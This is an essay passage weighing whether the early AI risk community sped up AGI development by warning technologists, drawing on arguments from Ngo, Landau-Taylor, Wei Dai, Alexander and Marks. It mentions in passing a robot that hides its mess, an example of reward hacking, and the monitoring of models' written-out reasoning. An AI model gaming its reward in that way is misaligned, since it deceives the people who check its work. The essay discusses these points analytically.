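Money may also affect which ideas spread. Muehlhauser describes how the economist Friedrich Hayek and his allies spent decades cultivating academics, journalists and think tanks before governments adopted their free-market ideas around 1980. He thinks the largest reason for their success may have been that those ideas suited big business and the rich. It suited investors to hear from the AI risk community that AI would be enormously powerful, but not that it might have to wait.

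## The case for the strategy and the case against it

People who know this history well mostly agree on what happened, but disagree about whether the early AI risk community should have foreseen how technologists would respond to its warning, and whether another audience would have responded better. The sharpest critics have spent years in or near the community, and some of its defenders work for companies it helped create.

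### Ngo's verdict

Richard Ngo was not close enough to the community in its early years to know how deliberately it courted technologists. He supposes that its members saw the impressive companies technologists had built and concluded that the founders would make good allies. He thinks their guess was reasonable but soon proved wrong. Even very successful people discussed AGI less sensibly than many anonymous commenters on LessWrong. When Musk and Altman learned that AGI was possible and would matter enormously, they set out to build it and share it widely, nearly the opposite of what the early rationalists wanted. Ngo used to attribute this to Silicon Valley's habit of acting fast. He now thinks that explanation is far too charitable and blames a desire for power.

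He concludes that the community meant to advance alignment faster than AI's abilities and mostly did the reverse, while some of its members became powerful. He does not firmly say whether faster AI is bad for the world. In *What just happened?*, he is confident only that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals cannot be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold them accountable.

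Ngo calls the underlying mistake "jumping down the slippery slope". People decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and then become one of the main forces bringing it about. His central example is Altman's May 2015 email to Musk, in which Altman treated AI as unstoppable and proposed building it before Google did. One of Ngo's readers objected that Altman had not made a mistake but had seen a chance to gain power and taken it. If the reader is right, a better argument about inevitability would not have stopped Altman, and the community's only alternative was to wait longer before telling people like him how much power was at stake.

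It takes time to find out that famous allies are unreliable, so Ngo blames MIRI little for approaching Silicon Valley early on, and he considers even Bostrom's *Superintelligence* an understandable mistake, if it was one. He is much more critical of effective altruists, especially Open Philanthropy, for continuing to defer to prestigious people after OpenAI's founding had shown the danger. His argument is therefore stronger against what the community did from 2015 onwards than against its original choice of audience.

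Ngo prefers the way Yudkowsky recruited people with a Harry Potter novel, which brought no prestige and, in his opinion, attracted people who thought more clearly. But clear thinking about AI risk did not keep people out of the AI companies. The novel's readers joined the same forums as everyone else, and by Ngo's own account people from those forums later did much of the work that made language models useful.

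### Landau-Taylor's warning

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the AI risk community spread the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful, and that this belief inspired software entrepreneurs to build it. He compares the community to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to new coal-burning power plants.

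He also argues that the harm was predictable, because he and others predicted it. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them then the head of MIRI, why they expected their campaign to help when it might inspire people to speed up the research they feared. Both already knew the argument and agreed that this could easily happen. Neither gave him any reason to think the benefits would outweigh this risk, and neither seemed very interested. He admits that his warning was wrong in one respect, because he had imagined a contest with foreign powers, like the Space Race, but the actual race was between American companies competing for profit.

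This is one man's memory of a private conversation, but it is believable. Wei Dai had warned the institute against its own plans in 2004, and Yudkowsky worried in 2010 about what careless people would do if knowledge of how to build powerful AI spread. The timing weakens the story a little, because by 2013 DeepMind already had its first investors and MIRI was cutting back its outreach for other reasons. If MIRI had listened, it might have been more careful about the company founders who became interested over the next two years, but it could not have undone the introduction to Thiel.

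Landau-Taylor has been around the rationalist community for a long time, but he is not defending its goals. In January 2025 he saw no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, which already looks like a poor judgement. He also doubts that delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and a later government would handle AI less well. If he is right about that, the community did little harm by speeding AI up. Like Ngo, he mainly shows that the community failed by its own standards.

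Landau-Taylor expects the same failure with governments. If campaigners convince Washington that AI is the key to the future, he thinks, it will take over the research, probably through the military, and employ many of the same researchers. Ngo also fears that the community is repeating its mistakes by persuading the US government to take AGI much more seriously. So far the government has left the research with the companies. But in September 2026 Trump accepted voluntary promises from them and backed the rapid building of data centres, which is at least as close to Landau-Taylor's prediction as to what the campaigners want. One critic of Ngo replies that a government is among the few bodies able to restrain a company such as Musk's xAI. Governments do differ from founders in this respect, since a founder who accepts the warning can restrain only his own company.

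### Were the insiders any wiser?

Wei Dai thinks Ngo blames the wrong thing, because people are very bad at strategy in general and MIRI was no exception. He objects that Ngo describes how Holden Karnofsky was misled about AGI for eight years, but leaves out that MIRI spent about as long planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. His objection implies that if the insiders' own plan was this reckless, finding them a better audience would have done little good.

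Ngo answered that he mostly did not blame Karnofsky for the eight years, but for making a very similar mistake right afterwards by favouring prestigious institutions with his grants. He also credited MIRI's plan with failing gracefully, because its first step was to develop a theory of how intelligent agents work, and when that proved too difficult, nobody had built anything dangerous. He doubted, too, that by 2016 MIRI still meant to build an AGI. Dai said he remembered no clear retraction of the plan until much later, and that a researcher who was there from 2015 to 2017 had told him MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Ngo seems to have been partly persuaded, because in *What just happened?* he writes that, as he understands it, MIRI wanted to build AGI itself.

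Ngo is right about MIRI's mathematics, which did little damage when it failed. But MIRI had also run the Singularity Summit and introduced people to investors. That work succeeded, and nobody could undo the result. Dai's objection makes the choice of audience look less like a mistake that only people dazzled by prestige would make, but it also gives another reason why a group so unsure of its plans should have been careful about whom it told.

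### The defence

Defenders of the strategy say that somebody was going to run the leading AI companies, and it is better for those people to know the arguments about risk. This is why some rationalists were relieved to see DeepMind and OpenAI in the lead. Scott Alexander makes a related argument against hostility to AI companies, which Katja Grace summarises in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. He argues that if safety advocates criticise people who advance AI, they will mostly discourage the most careful companies, and reckless ones will build advanced AI first.

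Alexander also made the opposite case in *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022), an essay recorded by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. He imagines oil companies and environmentalists as one happy "fossil fuel community" whose members go to the same parties, and where Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI was in much the same position. Building AI and making it safe could be complementary, as they are for aeroplanes, but many safety researchers believed their best hope was to delay superintelligence until they knew how to align it, which made it odd for them to celebrate a friend's job at an AI company.

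Sam Marks of Anthropic asks critics to consider the benefits of having such allies. Today's AI systems could do a good deal of damage but mostly don't. They often write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for work that is hard to check, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved. Marks thinks all of this could have been much worse, and that safety research improved some of it. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of them to luck. He compares the situation to the years before the First World War, when each government could give a fairly sensible reason for arming itself. Everywhere he looks in the AI race, he says, he finds someone under a "SAFETY" banner who can explain how they are calming things down. Marks himself suggested a less flattering comparison, likening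 his side to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective.

The other main defence is that nobody else would listen. The record mostly supports this for the years before 2012, and even Ngo says that Silicon Valley's elite were the main people who took the ideas seriously enough to act on them. But this only partly favours the strategy, because one way to act on the ideas was to build an AGI, and the people who started a race to do so had listened to the warning, unlike the professors who ignored it.

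One of Ngo's readers goes further and doubts that anyone made a mistake. He suspects that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to lead some people to compete to build it. If so, perhaps no other strategy would have produced much more safety relative to progress towards AGI. This is possible, but it assumes that all audiences were about equally likely to race. An investor who became excited about AGI in 2010 was better able to race than a philosopher, because the investor could pay for a company rather than just write a paper.

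### Would deep learning have brought the race anyway?

A third group thinks the early AI risk community gets too much blame and too much praise. They argue that deep learning worked, computers became cheaper, and large companies would have raced to exploit the technology whatever a few hundred worried people said. The journalist Karen Hao disagrees. In her book *Empire of AI*, which Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, she calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable", because it depended on billionaire backers, an unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo replies that she neglects Moore's law, the long trend of the number of components on a chip doubling about every two years. Sooner or later, somebody could have afforded to train a large language model without Altman's help.

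The two sides are partly talking about different things. Cheaper chips explain why such models were coming, but not why a company spent so much on them when it did. Without OpenAI, the commercial race might have begun a year or two later. That is a short delay in the history of computing, but it is a large fraction of the time anyone has had to work on alignment.

Some defenders repeat the argument that holding AI back only leads to a sudden jump later, because cheaper hardware would have piled up in the meantime. Ngo answers that the race itself has increased the supply of hardware. Investment in AI accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. The early start gave companies a reason to make many more chips than they otherwise would have.

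Someone who thinks the race was inevitable can still care a great deal about who leads it. The inevitability argument therefore fits well with the first defence, and OpenAI's founders reasoned this way. So it matters how people should count their own contribution to something they expect to happen anyway.

### Two groups and one company

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI company needs $10 million to start and would make powerful AI arrive 12 months sooner. Two groups of donors who worry about AI, called North and South, each have $10 million ready, so either could start the company alone.

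| Who pays | Does the company start? | Powerful AI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | Yes | 12 months |
| North only | Yes | 12 months |
| South only | Yes | 12 months |
| Neither group | No | 0 months |

North sees that keeping its money would change nothing, because South would still pay. South reasons the same way. Each group's marginal effect, the difference it makes given what the other does, is zero. But their joint effect, the difference between both paying and neither paying, is a full year.

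The problem remains even if each group is slightly unsure that the other will pay. If each puts the chance at 90%, it estimates its own expected effect as 10% of 12 months, or 1.2 months. Both then pay, and together they have taken responsibility for only 2.4 of the 12 months.

Economists can divide the whole amount using the Shapley value, which supposes that the groups arrive one after the other and credits each with the change its arrival makes. The first group to arrive accounts for 12 months and the second for none. Averaged over the two possible orders, each group is responsible for six months.

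An outsider, such as a large company that has never heard of either group, might also have built the same thing. If it would certainly have done so at the same time, the joint effect of North and South is zero as well. If there is a 50% chance that it would have, their expected joint effect is six months, or three months each. So "somebody else would have done it" is a good defence of the whole community only if that person or company is outside it. This is a problem for Paul Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback, because several of the people who might have replaced him shared his worries. In his email, Altman did point to an outsider, Google, but Google's strength in AI in 2015 came partly from DeepMind, which the community had helped to find its first funding.

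Ngo concludes from cases like this that if two groups are each trying to do something harmful, both are responsible, even though it would have happened if either one had stayed out. In *What just happened?*, he advises people to choose as though they were deciding for many others too, since others may copy the choice or reason their way to it independently. He compares people who base decisions on their marginal effect to an investor who knows the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. Many other investors have the same plan, and their buying makes the bubble bigger.

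This is good advice for a movement, but it can mislead a person acting alone. If South will certainly pay regardless of what North does, North delays nothing by refusing and loses any say in how the company is run. Ngo accepts that following his rule will sometimes mean losing something, but thinks being trustworthy is worth the loss. One reader asked him how far the rule goes, and whether people should refuse even to use ChatGPT. Another replied that the right thing is usually obvious to a five-year-old: tell the truth, spread important truths, and don't found companies that speed up AI. Those rules would have kept the community's members from starting or funding OpenAI. But the rules would not have helped them decide whom to warn, because in 2010 they thought they were spreading an important truth when they told technologists how powerful AI would be.

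### What would change a fair judge's mind

Demis Hassabis needed money to start DeepMind, but he did not need persuading. It is less clear whether Altman did. Hagey traces his interest in ambitious technology, including AI, partly to Thiel's complaint that technological progress had stagnated, which had nothing to do with the risk of extinction. She also mentions that Thiel and Altman discussed DeepMind's progress. The critics' case would be much weaker if Altman or Musk turned out to have written a plan for an AGI laboratory before reading Bostrom or hearing about DeepMind. The emails released so far support the critics, since the main reason given in them for starting a laboratory is fear of another company's AI.

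The evidence from inside the companies is mixed on whether the founders' concern about safety changed what they did. At DeepMind, Shane Legg set up an AGI safety team and also a secretive AGI team that some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team". In a comment on *What just happened?*, somebody who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism and to say that its AI would be "safe by design". Colleagues had to lobby for months to change this. The resistance came from the middle of the organisation, not its leaders, so even a worried founder could not count on his company to share his concern. At OpenAI, Brockman's journal from 2017 records a conversation in which Sutskever insists that nobody should create AGI before making it act in people's interests, and Musk announces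 that the "game is afoot".

Two comparisons count against the defence. Google, whose co-founder Larry Page was reportedly untroubled by human extinction, was slower to release a chatbot than OpenAI, which was founded partly out of fear of Google. Musk has known the arguments for longer than almost any other head of an AI company, yet he has not made xAI especially cautious. Marks himself thinks that joining a company to influence it from within is a weak plan at present, partly because employees will matter less as AI does more of the research, though he has found Anthropic's leaders generally open to good arguments. A fair judge should look for decisions that put a company at a disadvantage, such as holding back a release while a rival gained ground. If Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have made no more of these decisions than Meta, whose founder was never close to the community, then their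 leaders' knowledge of the arguments made little difference.

It is unclear whether the community could have won over academics before 2012. Rif Saurous, a graduate student at MIT from 1997 to 2002, has told Ngo that his laboratory more or less dismissed neural networks. Yann LeCun would visit and show impressive results, but the laboratory could not get such networks to train properly and preferred methods with better theory behind them. An academic campaign in those years might therefore have persuaded experts in methods that deep learning was about to replace, though their support would still have made the subject respectable earlier. Referees' reports on early papers about AI risk would help to settle the question. Better papers might have won over reviewers who mainly complained about loose arguments and missing experiments, but probably nothing would have won over reviewers who refused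 to consider the subject at all. It would also help to know whether somebody could have written a paper like "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2008. Programs that learned from rewards already existed, so the paper's example of a robot that hides its mess would have made sense to the people who built them.

*Could public concern have formed without products?* People can fear a machine that nobody has built. The schoolchildren who wrote essays for Richard Smalley worried about self-replicating robots, which still do not exist. It is less clear that such a fear lasts or leads adults to demand anything. The best evidence would come from polls before and after 2014–2015, when Musk, Hawking and Gates were warning about AI in the newspapers and ordinary people had no chatbots to try. If concern rose then and stayed high, the community could have begun a public campaign years before ChatGPT. If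 it faded within a few months, the strategy's defenders are right that the public would not yet have listened, however well anyone explained the danger.
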